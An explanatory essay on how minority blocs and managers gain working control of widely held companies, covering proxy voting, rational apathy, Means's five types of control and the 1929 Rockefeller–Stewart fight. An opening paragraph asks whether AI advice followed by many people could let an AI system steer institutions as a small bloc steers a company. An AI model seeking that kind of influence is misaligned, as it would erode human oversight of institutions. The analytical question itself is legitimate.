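# Working control by minority blocs under dispersed ownership, and what it implies for AI influence over institutions

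## How shareholder votes decide who runs a company

Working control is the practical ability to choose a company's board of directors without holding a majority of the votes. It arises under dispersed ownership, where many people own shares and none has a large stake (percentage of the voting shares). If the other owners do not act together, someone with far less than half of the shares can choose the board and, through it, decide what the company does.

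In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that as American companies grew, their original owners found it harder to keep a majority of the shares. The shares spread among many small holders, and power passed by default to the managers. This summary of their argument follows the sociologist Mark Mizruchi's *Berle and Means revisited* (2004).

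Two questions follow from their work. The first is how small a bloc, meaning a set of votes that always go the same way, can govern a company when the other votes are spread among many owners. The second is whether AI could gain influence over institutions in a similar way. An AI system owns no shares, but if many people take its advice, their decisions may move together much as if one holder had made them. Does having many separate human decision-makers then lower the share of influence an AI would need to steer an institution, as dispersed ownership lowers the stake an investor needs? In *2026 Proxy Season Review*, the governance adviser Shannon Saffari (2026) already tells companies to consider how AI will interpret what they disclose to shareholders. Both questions depend on how company elections work.

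### Shares, votes and the board

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on part of whatever the company pays out, and usually a vote. Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and many of the largest companies are legally based in Delaware, so its rules are a reasonable standard case. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Under this default, someone with a million shares has a million votes.

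Shareholders decide who runs a company by electing its board of directors at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*, directors manage the business or direct those who do, and they need not own shares. Shareholders also vote at the meeting on the company's auditor, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. The pay vote is not binding, so the board may award the pay even if shareholders reject it.

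A holder with more than half of all the shares can, under the ordinary rules, elect every director. A smaller holding can be enough, because only the shares that take part count. A meeting is valid once it has a quorum, a minimum number of shares whose holders attend or send someone to vote for them. In Delaware the default quorum is a majority of the shares, and a company may lower it to one third. Directors are then elected by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes take the seats. If two rival slates compete and barely half of the shares take part, just over a quarter of all the shares is enough to win. If the quorum is one third and only that many shares take part, just over a sixth is enough.

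Most director elections have no rival slate, and under plurality voting an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. *Annual Meetings of Stockholders* (Stuhlmiller, Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that nearly 66 percent of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, now require some form of majority vote in uncontested elections. Even so, a sitting director who falls short stays in office as a "holdover" unless the company has a resignation policy. Replacing a director generally requires someone to find a rival candidate and campaign for that person.

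### Owning, controlling and managing

*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) distinguishes between owning, controlling and managing an enterprise. Owning it means having an interest in it, so that one stands to gain or lose by what happens to it. Controlling it means having power over it, and managing it means taking action. A person can therefore own an enterprise without doing anything, but can hardly be said to manage it that way.

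Means gave the example of a child who owns a business. The child has every interest in its success but almost no power over it. A guardian, who may have very little interest in its success, has great power over it. People naturally say that the child owns the business and the guardian controls it. Neither has to manage it, since the guardian can hire a manager.

Means recognized that control of a large company is hard to define because power over it is spread widely. Every worker from the president to the office boy has a little, as do lenders, customers and the government. Means reserved the word "control" for the major powers. Because people usually exercise those through the board, the practical test was who has the actual power to select the directors, or a majority of them. The test has exceptions, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in its debt without choosing any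 directors, and its boundary is not always clear. But it gives an observer something definite to look for, and Means used it to sort companies into five types of control, two of which do not rest on a legal majority.

The definition does not require the person in control to own anything, so we can ask whether a manager, an adviser or an AI system in fact determines who sits on the board. Somewhat like the child, a small shareholder has an interest and hardly any power, but the shareholder does have a vote.

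### Voting by proxy

Few shareholders go to the meeting. Most live hundreds of miles away and are too busy, according to *Shareholder Voting*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They vote by proxy instead, authorising someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes. Management usually requests this authority. Under the rules described in the SEC's *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* (2024), it must send shareholders a statement of the matters up for a vote along with the card that grants the authority.

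Means thought that this procedure left small shareholders with almost no power. They could abstain, attend the meeting, or sign a proxy in favour of a committee that management had picked. Attending was pointless without a very large block of shares, so in practice they could either not vote or hand their votes to people they had no part in choosing.

The modern proxy card is better because it lets shareholders mark their wishes on each item. In a contested election, they now receive a universal proxy card, which lists both sides' candidates together. Voters can choose candidates from both sides, which improves a challenger's chances of winning at least one seat, as Gerut explains in *Activist investors have sharper claws—and they want board seats* (2024). However, the card doesn't give shareholders a reason to study it.

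The 2025 election at Phillips 66, an American oil refiner, was a contest of this kind. Elliott Investment Management, a hedge fund with more than $2.5 billion invested in the company, wanted it to sell or spin off its pipeline business. Elliott put up four candidates against the board's four. Anyone who held shares at the close of business on April 4 could vote at the online meeting on May 21. In Phillips 66's *PSX 2025 Definitive Proxy Statement* (2025), the board asked shareholders to return its white proxy card and disregard any gold card from Elliott. Shareholders could vote for any of the candidates on either card. A later card cancelled an earlier one, so both sides could still try to win over shareholders who had already voted.

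Elliott won two seats on the Phillips 66 board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). Elliott could not have won the whole board that day because the company divided its directors into three classes with three-year terms, as Delaware law permits, and only one class was up for election. With about a third of the seats open each year, even a challenger who wins all of them needs two annual meetings to reach a majority.

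### Why a holder of 100 shares does not study the ballot

In a hypothetical company with 10 million shares, one investor owns 500,000 (5 percent) and 95,000 other people own 100 each. A rival slate of directors would run the company better, adding $2 to the value of each share.

A holder of 100 shares gains $200 if the rival slate wins. Finding out whether the rivals really are better takes an evening with a long proxy statement, which the holder would value at, say, $50. But the $200 arrives whether or not this particular holder votes. All that the evening buys is the chance that 100 votes out of 10 million settle the result. If *p* is that chance, *B* the gain from winning and *c* the cost of casting an informed vote, voting pays only when

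*p* × *B* > *c*.

With these figures, *p* would have to exceed one in four. If *p* is one in a thousand, which is a generous estimate, the evening is worth 20 cents.

Each of the 95,000 holders can make the same calculation and not vote. If they all did this, each would be making a sensible choice, but together they would give up $19 million to save evenings worth $4.75 million. Legal scholars call this rational apathy. Real shareholders are not quite so calculating, but by FINRA's figures, typically only a quarter to a third of individuals vote, compared with around 90 percent of institutions.

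In *Freeriders and Underdogs*, Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu (2025) argue that apathy matters more because it reduces turnout unevenly between the two sides. They begin from the same inequality and add a group of "regular" voters, such as company insiders and index funds, who vote whatever their chance of deciding the result. If the regulars lean towards the side that most shareholders favour, other supporters of that side see a comfortable lead and stay away, while their opponents see that they are behind and turn out. They fitted this model to 65,022 proposals at American companies between 2003 and 2020, and estimated a 14 percent probability that the result differed from what full participation would have produced. Making voting easier does not always help, because the first people it brings in are opponents, who were already more inclined to vote.

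The 14 percent figure comes from the model, and nobody has observed it directly. It depends on the assumption that shareholders have different preferences but the same information. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for working control because it means a minority can gain from the majority's confidence as well as its indifference.

Low turnout can also lead companies to change their voting rules. Some brokers vote on routine matters for clients who send no instructions, which helps companies reach a quorum. Two of the largest, Charles Schwab and TD Ameritrade, stopped doing so. Christian Hutzler, an accounting researcher, found that the number of meetings that came within 10 percent of missing their quorum rose from 51 before the change to 204 after it (*How Disengaged Retail Voters Affect Corporate Governance*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The companies most exposed to the change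 became more likely to lower their quorum requirements, which Hutzler warns may let smaller groups of investors control outcomes. These companies also worked harder to get individuals to vote, apparently with success. Support for management's recommendations then fell, which suggests that not all of the shareholders who had stayed silent were content.

### What it costs to organise the others

Somebody could try to organise the 95,000, but Means expected the cost of writing to tens or hundreds of thousands of shareholders, and perhaps of running a publicity campaign, to deter all but the very wealthy. *Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025) reports that challengers budgeted an average of about $1.8 million for a contest in the 2025 season and companies about $4.6 million. Ten years earlier the averages were roughly $636,000 and $1.6 million. Elliott's campaign at Phillips 66 cost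 about $33 million. The company's proxy solicitor supplied more than 60 people to contact shareholders, while Elliott used 48.

In the invented company, only the investor with 5 percent could consider paying for a campaign. A better board would gain shareholders $20 million in total, and that investor's share would be $1 million. An average campaign costs $1.8 million, so the investor would lose $800,000 even after winning. A challenger certain of victory would need a 9 percent stake to break even.

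Sitting directors may use the company's money to fund their campaign, while challengers generally pay for their own and can hope for repayment only if they win, as the Delaware judge Lori Will explained in *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc* (2022). Guhan Subramanian, an expert witness in the case, knew of no contest in which the company had failed to pay the incumbents' costs. Aranow and Einhorn, in an older law review article, *Corporate Proxy Contests*, counted ready access to the corporate treasury among management's most important advantages.

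Repayment after a victory helps the 5 percent investor only a little, because the investor would still need roughly a two-in-three chance of winning to break even. All shareholders also bear the cost of the company's defence in proportion to their shares, so the investor pays for 5 percent of the campaign against its own candidates, about $230,000 at the average budget. That raises the required chance of winning to about three in four.

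Only the board as a body, not the chief executive, can decide to spend company money on a campaign for board seats. Aerojet's eight directors had split evenly, with the chief executive in one camp and the executive chair in the other, so the board could not approve the spending. Vice Chancellor Will ordered the company to stay neutral and refused a request that it set aside $20 million for both campaigns. Delaware law also allows companies to adopt bylaws that repay challengers' campaign costs, so incumbents' funding advantage is partly a matter of choice.

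It is harder to tell whether spending more helps challengers win these contests. According to Booth's figures, challengers who gained at least one seat in 2025 had spent nearly $5 million on average, while those who gained none had spent barely a third of that. Companies spent about $5.6 million whether they won or lost. Investors with a strong case may simply be willing to spend more on it, so the spending may not be why they won seats.

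A fight over board seats can be worth the cost to a large enough investor. The 2024 fight between Disney and Trian Fund Management, an investment firm that at one point controlled about $3 billion of Disney shares, cost the two sides an estimated $65 million or more. Trian won no seats, but Gerut recounts that its founder, Nelson Peltz, reportedly made $1 billion on the position, though nobody can say how much of that came from the campaign. A holder of 100 Disney shares got the same rise in share price without spending anything on the fight.

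With costs like these, both sides have good reason to settle before the meeting. Of the 98 campaigns that ended in 2026, only six went to a shareholder vote, by Saffari's count, and 57 of the 58 board seats that challengers gained came through settlements. Votes presumably still affect the settlements, because each side has to guess how an election would go. Each can count a bloc's votes in full if they are certain, but has to allow for the chance that many of the 95,000 won't vote.

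## Working control as Berle and Means defined it

A holder with a majority of the votes does not have to guess how many other shareholders will vote. Means divided his five types of control mainly by whether the people in control have a legal right to cast most of the votes. In three types they do, because they own almost the whole company, own a majority of its shares, or use a legal device that gives them most of the votes for a smaller investment. In the other two, minority control and management control, they have control in fact but no legal right to a majority. They can choose the board only because other shareholders lend them votes or leave votes unused.

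Only minority control and management control are forms of working control. In Means's day people used the phrase mainly for large minority holders, but it also fits managers who own almost no stock, because they too choose the board without a majority. Berle and Means carried these ideas into their 1932 book. Means warned that no sharp line separates one type from the next, and several of his examples fall between two types.

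### Control with a legal majority

The Ford Motor Company was Means's example of almost complete ownership. Henry Ford and his family owned all of it and Ford ran it, so ownership, control and management had not separated.

The separation of ownership from control begins with majority control. Someone with 51 percent of the shares has nearly all the power of a sole owner, although amending the charter or closing the company down may take a larger vote. A compact group holding the other 49 percent can at least question the majority's decisions at meetings and in court, but that check disappears when those shares are spread among thousands of strangers. Few of the largest companies Means studied had a majority holder, because half the shares of such a company cost so much.

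A legal device lets an investor control a majority of the votes with less capital. The most important one among very large companies was the pyramid. Suppose an investor owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of a second company, which owns 51 percent of a railway. The investor elects the holding company's board, that board decides how to vote in the second company, and so on down to the railway. The investor therefore controls the railway with an interest of only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent. If each company also raises half its money from bonds and nonvoting preferred shares, 51 percent of the votes requires about a quarter of the capital at each level, and after three levels the investor's interest is below 2 percent.

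The Van Sweringen brothers built a pyramid of this kind over American railways. By 1930 they controlled eight major railways with combined assets of more than $2 billion, though they had invested less than $20 million of their own, under 1 percent of the total investment. Their share of the capital fell from 51 percent at the General Securities Corporation, at the top of the pyramid, to 8 percent at the Alleghany Corporation below it, 4 percent at the Chesapeake Corporation, less than 1 percent at the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of 1 percent at its subsidiary, the Hocking Valley.

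Most of the brothers' control came from holding a majority of the votes, not from working control. Where their companies held 51 percent, the other owners would have lost even if they had united. A pyramid reduces the investment needed to hold a majority, whereas working control doesn't require one. Means noted in passing that the brothers combined the two. At some points in the pyramid, notably Alleghany, control rested on a large minority interest. Their hold on everything below Alleghany therefore depended on Alleghany's other shareholders not uniting.

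A legal majority also gives no protection against creditors. Both the Van Sweringen pyramid and a similar one that Samuel Insull had built from electricity companies went bankrupt in the Great Depression, when debts that had seemed prudent proved ruinous, according to Becht and DeLong (2005), in *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?*

Other devices changed the number of votes attached to each share. At Dodge Brothers, the car maker, neither the preferred shares nor four fifths of the common shares could vote for directors. The bank Dillon, Read and Company owned 250,001 voting shares, just over half of that class. This investment of less than $2.25 million gave the bank legal control of a company worth $130 million. The New York Stock Exchange then refused to list new issues of non-voting common shares, and some companies turned to cheap shares with extra votes. Cities Service,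 a utility group, sold a million preferred shares at $1 each. Each carried one vote, while a common share carried a twentieth of a vote, so the buyer got 27 percent of the votes in a billion-dollar company for $1 million.

Means discussed Cities Service under control through legal devices, but the buyer held only 27 percent of the votes. The device let the buyer acquire those votes cheaply. That minority was enough for virtual control because the company's other shares were scattered among roughly 380,000 common holdings and 81,000 preferred ones.

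A voting trust goes furthest in separating votes from ownership. Shareholders hand their voting rights to trustees, who need not own any stock, and receive certificates that entitle them to dividends. Most states limited how long a trust could run, but the trustees of the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, which ran New York subways, could renew a five-year agreement five times without asking the certificate holders, for thirty years in all. Trustees hold their power openly and have to answer for it, while a person with working control need never admit to having it. Means thought this was why large companies seldom used voting trusts.

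### How a minority holder gets a majority

In Means's account, minority control exists when a person or small group owns enough shares to dominate a company through them. The holder starts with a nucleus, a substantial stake that is always voted the same way. Because this stake is less than half, the holder gathers proxies from scattered owners to reach a majority of the votes cast. This works only if nobody else has a stake large enough to serve as the nucleus of a rival majority.

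The size of the advantage depends on turnout, the percentage of eligible votes that are cast. If the holder's stake is *s* and turnout is *t*, both as fractions of all the votes, the holder needs more than

(*t*/2 − *s*) / (*t* − *s*)

of the other votes cast. With a stake of 15 percent and turnout of 80 percent, that comes to about 38 percent, so an opponent who owns no shares has to win about 62 percent of the same voters. If turnout falls to 50 percent, the holder needs only about 29 percent. At 30 percent turnout the holder is within a vote of winning alone.

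In a small company, a rival can respond by buying a majority of the shares, or enough to attract the remaining votes in a contest. In a large company, this is nearly impossible. Means judged that no outsider could in practice buy a majority of General Motors, and that even a Rockefeller would hesitate to buy a majority of Standard Oil of Indiana. The rival can instead try to unite existing owners, but this gets harder as ownership spreads.

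Becht and DeLong estimated how many of the largest shareholders it took to form a majority at Standard Oil of New Jersey, now Exxon. The eight largest together owned more than half of the shares in 1912. A majority would have taken the largest 18 in 1920, between 40 and 80 in the late 1920s, and about 600 in 1950, too many to act together without an organisation. The estimates are rough. The yearly records gave only the number of holders with more than 1,000 shares and their combined holding, so Becht and DeLong filled in the rest by assuming that large holdings follow a power law, in which a few holders own a great deal and the number of holders rises steeply as holdings shrink. In the one year when they could check, the method put the twenty largest holders at 36 percent and the true figure was 30. The records themselves show the same trend, with 105 holders owning 75 percent of the company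 in 1912 and 2,142 owning 62 percent in 1950.

Some families dispersed their shares deliberately. William Vanderbilt sold his majority of the New York Central Railway in 1879, and the Guggenheims sold theirs in a large smelting company in 1908 and 1909. Both wanted to invest in other ventures and expected to keep control through their influence over the board. Their bankers and lawyers told them that splitting the stock into small lots would leave them as firmly in charge as a majority would. Becht and DeLong conclude that these owners were probably right for a few years but wrong over generations.

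The Vanderbilt sale was an early example of how such owners lost control. The banker Junius Morgan planned to sell the shares mainly to English investors, who would sign their proxies over to his son, J. P. Morgan, a banker they trusted. The son would then sit on the railway's board and cast the investors' votes.

Means saw the same weakness in minority control generally. The holder needs other shareholders' proxies, and management collects them. Nobody notices this dependence until the two sides disagree and the holder has to compete for votes against managers he or she put in place.

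### Companies with no large owner

Management control exists when nobody owns enough shares to form the nucleus of a voting majority. The Pennsylvania Railroad was Means's clearest case. A committee of the House of Representatives had looked behind the names of brokers and nominees to find who really owned the railroad at the end of 1929. The largest holder, a savings association for the railway's employees, had 0.34 percent of the shares, and the next largest, an individual, had about 0.2 percent. The twenty largest together had 2.7 percent. They included insurance companies, an English investors' association, and the family of the cinema owner Marcus Loew, and they had no obvious reason to act together.

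With half of the shares voting, the employees' association would have needed 49.7 percent of the other votes to win an election, almost the same as someone with no shares. All twenty voting as a bloc would still have needed about 47 percent. No director held as much as a tenth of 1 percent of the shares, and Means calculated that the directors together held at most 0.7 percent.

The existing management controlled the proxies. It appointed the committee that received the signed forms, and the committee elected the next board, so the board could choose its own successors. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

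The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was another of Berle and Means's main examples. *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* (Lipartito and Morii, 2010) describes how AT&T's president refused a board seat to the financier Clarence Mackay. Between 1905 and 1907, Mackay had bought about 5 percent of the shares, four times as much as the next largest owner held. The president argued that every director served all the stockholders and that no single interest should have its own representative. Mackay replied that, by this reasoning, it would be better if directors owned no stock at all.

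Mackay's 5 percent was a very large stake for a company with so many owners, but the AT&T directors who opposed him controlled far more votes. They personally owned about 2 percent, voted another 36 percent that the company held in its own treasury under a trust agreement, and had proxies as well. Because this legal arrangement gave the managers such a large block, AT&T at that time was a poor example of management control resting on dispersion alone. Lipartito and Morii add that AT&T was exceptional in how many shareholders it had and how little any of them owned, and that many American firms were still substantially in family hands.

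Management control has no legal foundation, and shareholders sometimes revolted against it. In 1929 a minority group threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had become thoroughly unpopular, reportedly in part because they tried to turn their customers into vegetarians. Managers could also act before a revolt. When those of Baltimore's Consolidated Gas, Electric Light and Power Company saw a minority holding growing, they organised a voting trust that gave them a legal majority. They broke up the minority and ended the trust after a year.

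Shareholder revolts were more common than Means's view suggests. He thought that as ownership spread, only something close to a revolution could dislodge the people in control. Brian Cheffins, a law professor at Cambridge, searched two newspapers for shareholder contests at American public companies between 1900 and 1949 and found 279, as he reports in *Opening History's Shareholder Activism Black Box* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Control of the board was at stake in nearly three fifths of them. The challengers got everything they wanted in more than a third of the contests and part of it in another eighth.

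That is still fewer than six contests a year, although Cheffins expects that the newspapers missed some. The success rate also can't be used to predict what would have happened at a typical company, since people tend to start contests they have some hope of winning. Cheffins offers a partial explanation that fits Means's scheme well. Sizeable stakes were common in this period, and a shareholder with one could challenge the managers after falling out with them, while other unhappy shareholders had only to sign a form to support the challenge.

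### Rockefeller against Stewart

The best-known quarrel of this kind was at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of the voting shares, counting those of his family and of charitable institutions, and Means thought Rockefeller had been in substantial control for years. The company had grown very fast under its chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart.

The dispute between Rockefeller and Stewart began with the Teapot Dome scandal over leases of government oil reserves. Senators wanted to know what had happened to the profits of the Continental Trading Company, which had been turned into government bonds after an oil deal that Stewart had guaranteed. In February 1928 Stewart told them that he had not personally received any of the bonds and knew nothing about their distribution. On April 24 he testified that $759,500 worth had passed through him, but said he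 was only a "conduit". Three days later Rockefeller asked him to resign, in a letter printed in Time's *Rockefeller v. Stewart*. Stewart had promised some weeks before to resign if Rockefeller asked.

Stewart stayed on as chairman. Rockefeller wrote again about a special shareholders' meeting, and Stewart's office announced that no meeting was contemplated, Time reported. Rockefeller had nearly 15 percent of the shares and years of influence, but he could not remove Stewart by asking, and he had to wait ten months for a vote at the annual meeting on March 7, 1929. Stewart refused to let him use the company's proxy machinery.

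Rockefeller and Stewart therefore both had to collect proxies from some 58,000 stockholders, by Time's count. Rockefeller wrote to them at considerable expense. While in Egypt, he hired former Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes to handle legal problems at the meeting, according to Time's *Rockefeller vs Stewart*. The whole board supported Stewart. During the fight, the directors declared a cash dividend of $1.12½ and a 50 percent stock dividend, which gave shareholders one new share for every two they held. Time took this as a reminder that the directors could make shareholders money.

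Stewart also appealed to the thousands of employees who owned shares. Their votes were not secret, because each had to sign a proxy form in his or her own name, and they might reasonably fear the winner's displeasure if they backed the loser. An American newspaper predicted that many would avoid the choice by selling their shares, according to Papers Past's *Battle of Oil Giants*, a press report from the day after the meeting.

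Rockefeller's candidates received 5,519,210 votes and Stewart's received 2,954,986. Rockefeller's side therefore won 65 percent of the votes cast, representing 59 percent of the 9,284,688 shares outstanding. Stewart left the company. Means concluded that control had remained with Rockefeller, "to a considerable degree" because of the 14.5 percent holding and partly because of less tangible factors. He suggested that the case probably marked the dividing line between minority control and management control.

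We can check that reading against the figures. A 14.5 percent stake was about 1,346,000 shares. If all of those shares were voted for Rockefeller's candidates, the other shareholders cast about 7,128,000 votes, and roughly 58.5 percent of those also went to his candidates.

| What happens to Rockefeller's shares | Votes for his candidates | Votes for Stewart's |
|---|---|---|
| They vote for his candidates, as in 1929 | 5,519,000 | 2,955,000 |
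| They do not vote | 4,173,000 | 2,955,000 |
| They vote for Stewart's candidates | 4,173,000 | 4,301,000 |

Rockefeller would have won by more than 1.2 million votes even if his own shares had not been voted. In that sense his stake did not decide the election, and most of the votes that removed Stewart came from people Rockefeller had to persuade. But if his shares had been voted for Stewart, Stewart would have won by about 128,000 votes. At a turnout of 91 percent, the side with Rockefeller's 14.5 percent stake needed only about 41 percent of the other votes, while its opponents needed 59 percent. The other shareholders gave Rockefeller slightly less than 59 percent of their votes, so his stake would have been just enough for Stewart to win.

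Rockefeller's stake probably mattered more before the vote than during it. Because of the stake, the chairman had felt obliged to promise Rockefeller his resignation, and Rockefeller had far more reason to pay for a campaign than a holder of 100 shares would have had. The other shareholders could vote for rival candidates only if someone put them up first.

It is much harder to separate the effect of Rockefeller's stake from the effect of his reputation and circumstances. He was rich, had one of the most famous names in America, and was running against a chairman who had contradicted himself before the Senate. The press treated the contest as a question of right and wrong, which must have helped him with people who cared little who held the largest block. Means asked whether men with less prestige could have kept control with 15 percent, and whether Rockefeller could have done so with appreciably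 less. One election isn't enough evidence to answer either question. It shows only that 14.5 percent was enough to defeat a determined management when the holder also had a strong case and a famous name.

Rockefeller's win also cannot be explained simply by shareholder passivity, because holders of more than nine tenths of the shares voted, after months of newspaper coverage. If holders of only half the shares had voted, he would have needed about 30 percent of the other votes instead of 41 percent. The publicity helped his case, but by raising turnout it also reduced the advantage of his stake.

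### The 200 largest companies

To find out how common each type of control was, Means tried to determine who ultimately controlled each of the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929. These were 42 railways, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies. Together they had assets of $81.2 billion, nearly half the assets of all non-financial corporations.

| Ultimate control | Percentage of companies | Percentage of their combined wealth |
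|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | 6 | 4 |
| Majority ownership | 5 | 2 |
| Legal device | 21 | 22 |
| Minority control | 23 | 14 |
| Management control | 44 | 58 |
| In the hands of a receiver | 1 | negligible |

Minority control and management control together put 67 percent of the companies, with 72 percent of the wealth, under working control. Owners with half or more of the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth. By these figures, the average company under management control was more than twice as large as the average company under minority control, as expected if ownership spreads as companies grow.

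Means used percentage cutoffs to classify the companies in the table. He counted a company as almost completely owned if a compact group seemed to have at least 80 percent, and as majority-owned if the public seemed to have between 20 and 50 percent. He set the border between minority control and management control at roughly 20 percent. He knew of no dominant holding above 5 percent in any company he placed under management control. For stakes between 5 and 20 percent, he usually recorded joint control and counted half the company under each heading in the table above.

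Means gave no calculation for the 20 percent line and did not always keep to it. The du Pont family reportedly had 14 percent of the votes in the United States Rubber Company, which had about 26,000 shareholders. Means classified the company as under minority control, partly because a director of the du Ponts' own company had become its president. The Belgian chemical firm Solvay had 18.1 percent of Allied Chemical and Dye through an investment company that shared three of Allied's ten directors. Means classified that case as doubtful, but presumably minority control. In both cases he also considered signs of who was choosing the leadership, as his definition required, and another researcher with the same facts could have decided differently.

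Means had reasonably definite information about who was in control for nearly two thirds of the companies. For others he pieced together newspaper reports, and for some of the doubtful ones he relied on general "street knowledge", meaning what people in finance believed. He called many of the entries "careful guesses" and thought that some managers would themselves have been puzzled to say who was in control.

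He had one good check on his railway entries. He had classified the largest companies of 1927 before the House committee published its study of railway ownership, and when he compared his entries with the committee's findings, he found almost no mistakes. But regulation had made railways and utilities publish far more than other businesses. The check did not cover the industrial companies, which made up more than half of the list and whose entries he trusted least.

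Hidden holdings could have biased the result towards management control. Owners could keep shares in the names of brokers or nominees, and a company with no known large owner looked like one that its managers ran. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, identifying the owners behind those names reduced the combined holding of the twenty largest shareholders from 3.6 to 2.7 percent, because brokers mostly held shares for many small investors. At a company with a secretive large owner, the same inquiry could have revealed a controlling stake.

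The word "ultimate" in the table also affects the count. If managers controlled one company, and that company dominated a second through a minority stake, Means put both under management control. On this basis he put 26 of the 42 railways under management control, though some of them had another railway as a large shareholder. The 44 percent is therefore the share of companies in which the chain of ownership appeared to end with managers, not the share with no substantial owner.

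Joint control was another source of doubt. Means listed only five companies as divided between two controlling groups, but he concluded that such sharing was probably more typical of big corporations than his list indicated. When a large holder needs the managers' proxies and the managers need that holder's consent, the company fits neither minority control nor management control. Standard Oil of Indiana had probably been in that position for years before 1928, while nobody had reason to find out which side could win.

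Becht and DeLong regroup the surveyed companies into 11 percent controlled by large owners, 44 percent controlled by incumbents with a much reduced stake, and 44 percent that management was "alleged" to have taken over. Historians have since questioned how typical the last group was, but Cheffins and Steven Bank, in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009), still consider the separation of ownership and control an appropriate starting point for studying American companies. Later researchers had access to better ownership records than Means, but they too had to decide how large a stake counts as control.

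## Fixed ownership thresholds and the later surveys

Means drew the line between minority control and management control at about 20 percent, but departed from it when he had other evidence about who chose the board. Many later researchers simply picked a percentage and counted a company as owner-controlled if its largest holding reached that level, and as management-controlled otherwise. Anyone with the same records can repeat such a count without relying on street knowledge. But the choice of percentage can determine whether owners appear to control most companies or only a few.

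### Where the 20 percent line came from

The figure predates Berle and Means. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, traces its history in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025). A 1927 manual on corporate procedure reported that the railway magnate E. H. Harriman had admitted to investigators that 20 percent of a railway's shares was enough for absolute control. The manual also cited the view of Dillon, Read, the bank behind Dodge Brothers, that "15% or 20% of stock in friendly hands" would ordinarily be enough if the remaining shares were well scattered. The same year, the Harvard economist William Ripley wrote that nobody could outvote a 15 or 20 percent block in a company with 300,000 scattered holdings.

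These figures were experienced people's estimates, not measurements. Rockefeller's victory at Standard Oil of Indiana then gave them a famous example. Laster writes in *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Berle and Means treated about 15 percent as the least a shareholder needed for control without management's support, and 20 percent as a more reasonable line for presuming control. Dillon, Read's estimate applied only if the shares were in friendly hands and opponents were scattered, but researchers who used a fixed threshold kept the number and dropped both conditions.

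The 10 percent threshold owes more to disclosure rules. By the 1960s, Laster reports, American lawyers presumed that a 10 percent holder controlled a widely held company if the holder and management were on the same side. One reason they gave was that companies already had to list holders of that size on a federal form. Since 1935, public companies had also had to report annually what their directors, officers and 10 percent holders owned. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* notes that regulators did not lower the figure for outside investors to 5 percent until 1977, so earlier researchers who wanted to use a 5 percent threshold had to search the financial press or ask large investors directly.

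### The official survey of 1940

The Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and President Franklin Roosevelt had set up to investigate concentrated economic power, had legal data-gathering powers that Means had lacked. It obtained data on the 20 largest shareholdings in each of the 200 largest American non-financial companies in the late 1930s. The committee used a broader rule than a single percentage. It found a "center of control" wherever an identifiable group held a sizeable block of shares, or where a group with a smaller stake had its own people in management and the other shares were highly dispersed.

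By this rule, only 61 of the 200 companies, or 31 percent, had no center of control. Families controlled 77, other corporations controlled 56, and families and corporations jointly controlled six, according to Cheffins's *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* (2019). *Time* reported that little more than 1 percent of shareholders held most of the votes in the average large company, although some of the best-known companies, including AT&T and Eastman Kodak, were exceptions.

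Means had classified 44 percent of the largest companies as management-controlled a decade earlier. The gap probably reflects better records and a broader rule more than any change in ownership. Cheffins notes that Berle and Means counted 88 companies as management-controlled but had direct evidence for only 21 of them that nobody held 20 percent. They classified the rest by presumption or as cases of "ultimate" control.

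The economist Robert Gordon re-examined the committee's figures in 1945 and nearly reversed its conclusion. He removed 24 companies that were owned by or leased to another corporation. The committee had found a dominant group of shareholders in 118 of the remaining 176. But in 60 of those 118 the group held less than 30 percent, and in 33 of the 60 two or more families or corporations shared the holding. Gordon concluded that fewer than a third of the 176 companies probably had a small, compact group whose own stake was large enough to give it control.

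Gordon and the committee disagreed mainly about what to count as a bloc. The committee had added several families' shares together, as though the families would always vote the same way. Gordon was right that a list of holdings cannot establish this, but it cannot rule it out either. Two families that had run a company together for decades might well have voted as a bloc.

### Larner's 10 percent line and the 5 percent surveys

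In the 1960s the economist Robert Larner repeated the Berle and Means survey with 1963 data and a 10 percent ownership threshold for control. He found no controlling owner in 85 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies and 75 percent of the largest 500. He judged the "managerial revolution" to be "close to complete".

Halving the threshold makes it easier for a company to count as owner-controlled, so on its own it would have reduced the share under management control. It therefore cannot explain why Larner's figure was so much higher than the 44 percent for 1929. But other researchers soon reached very different results. Cheffins and Bank collect many of them, including those in the table below.

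| Survey | Companies | Stake that counted as control | Percentage with no controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larner | 200 largest non-financial, 1963 | 10 percent | 85 |
| Chevalier | 200 largest manufacturers, 1965 | 5 percent and a seat on the board | 40 |
| Pedersen and Tabb | 597 large companies, 1970 | 5 percent, held by one party or by management together | 15 |
| Herman | 200 largest non-financial, 1974 | 5 percent, held by a "control" group | 83 |

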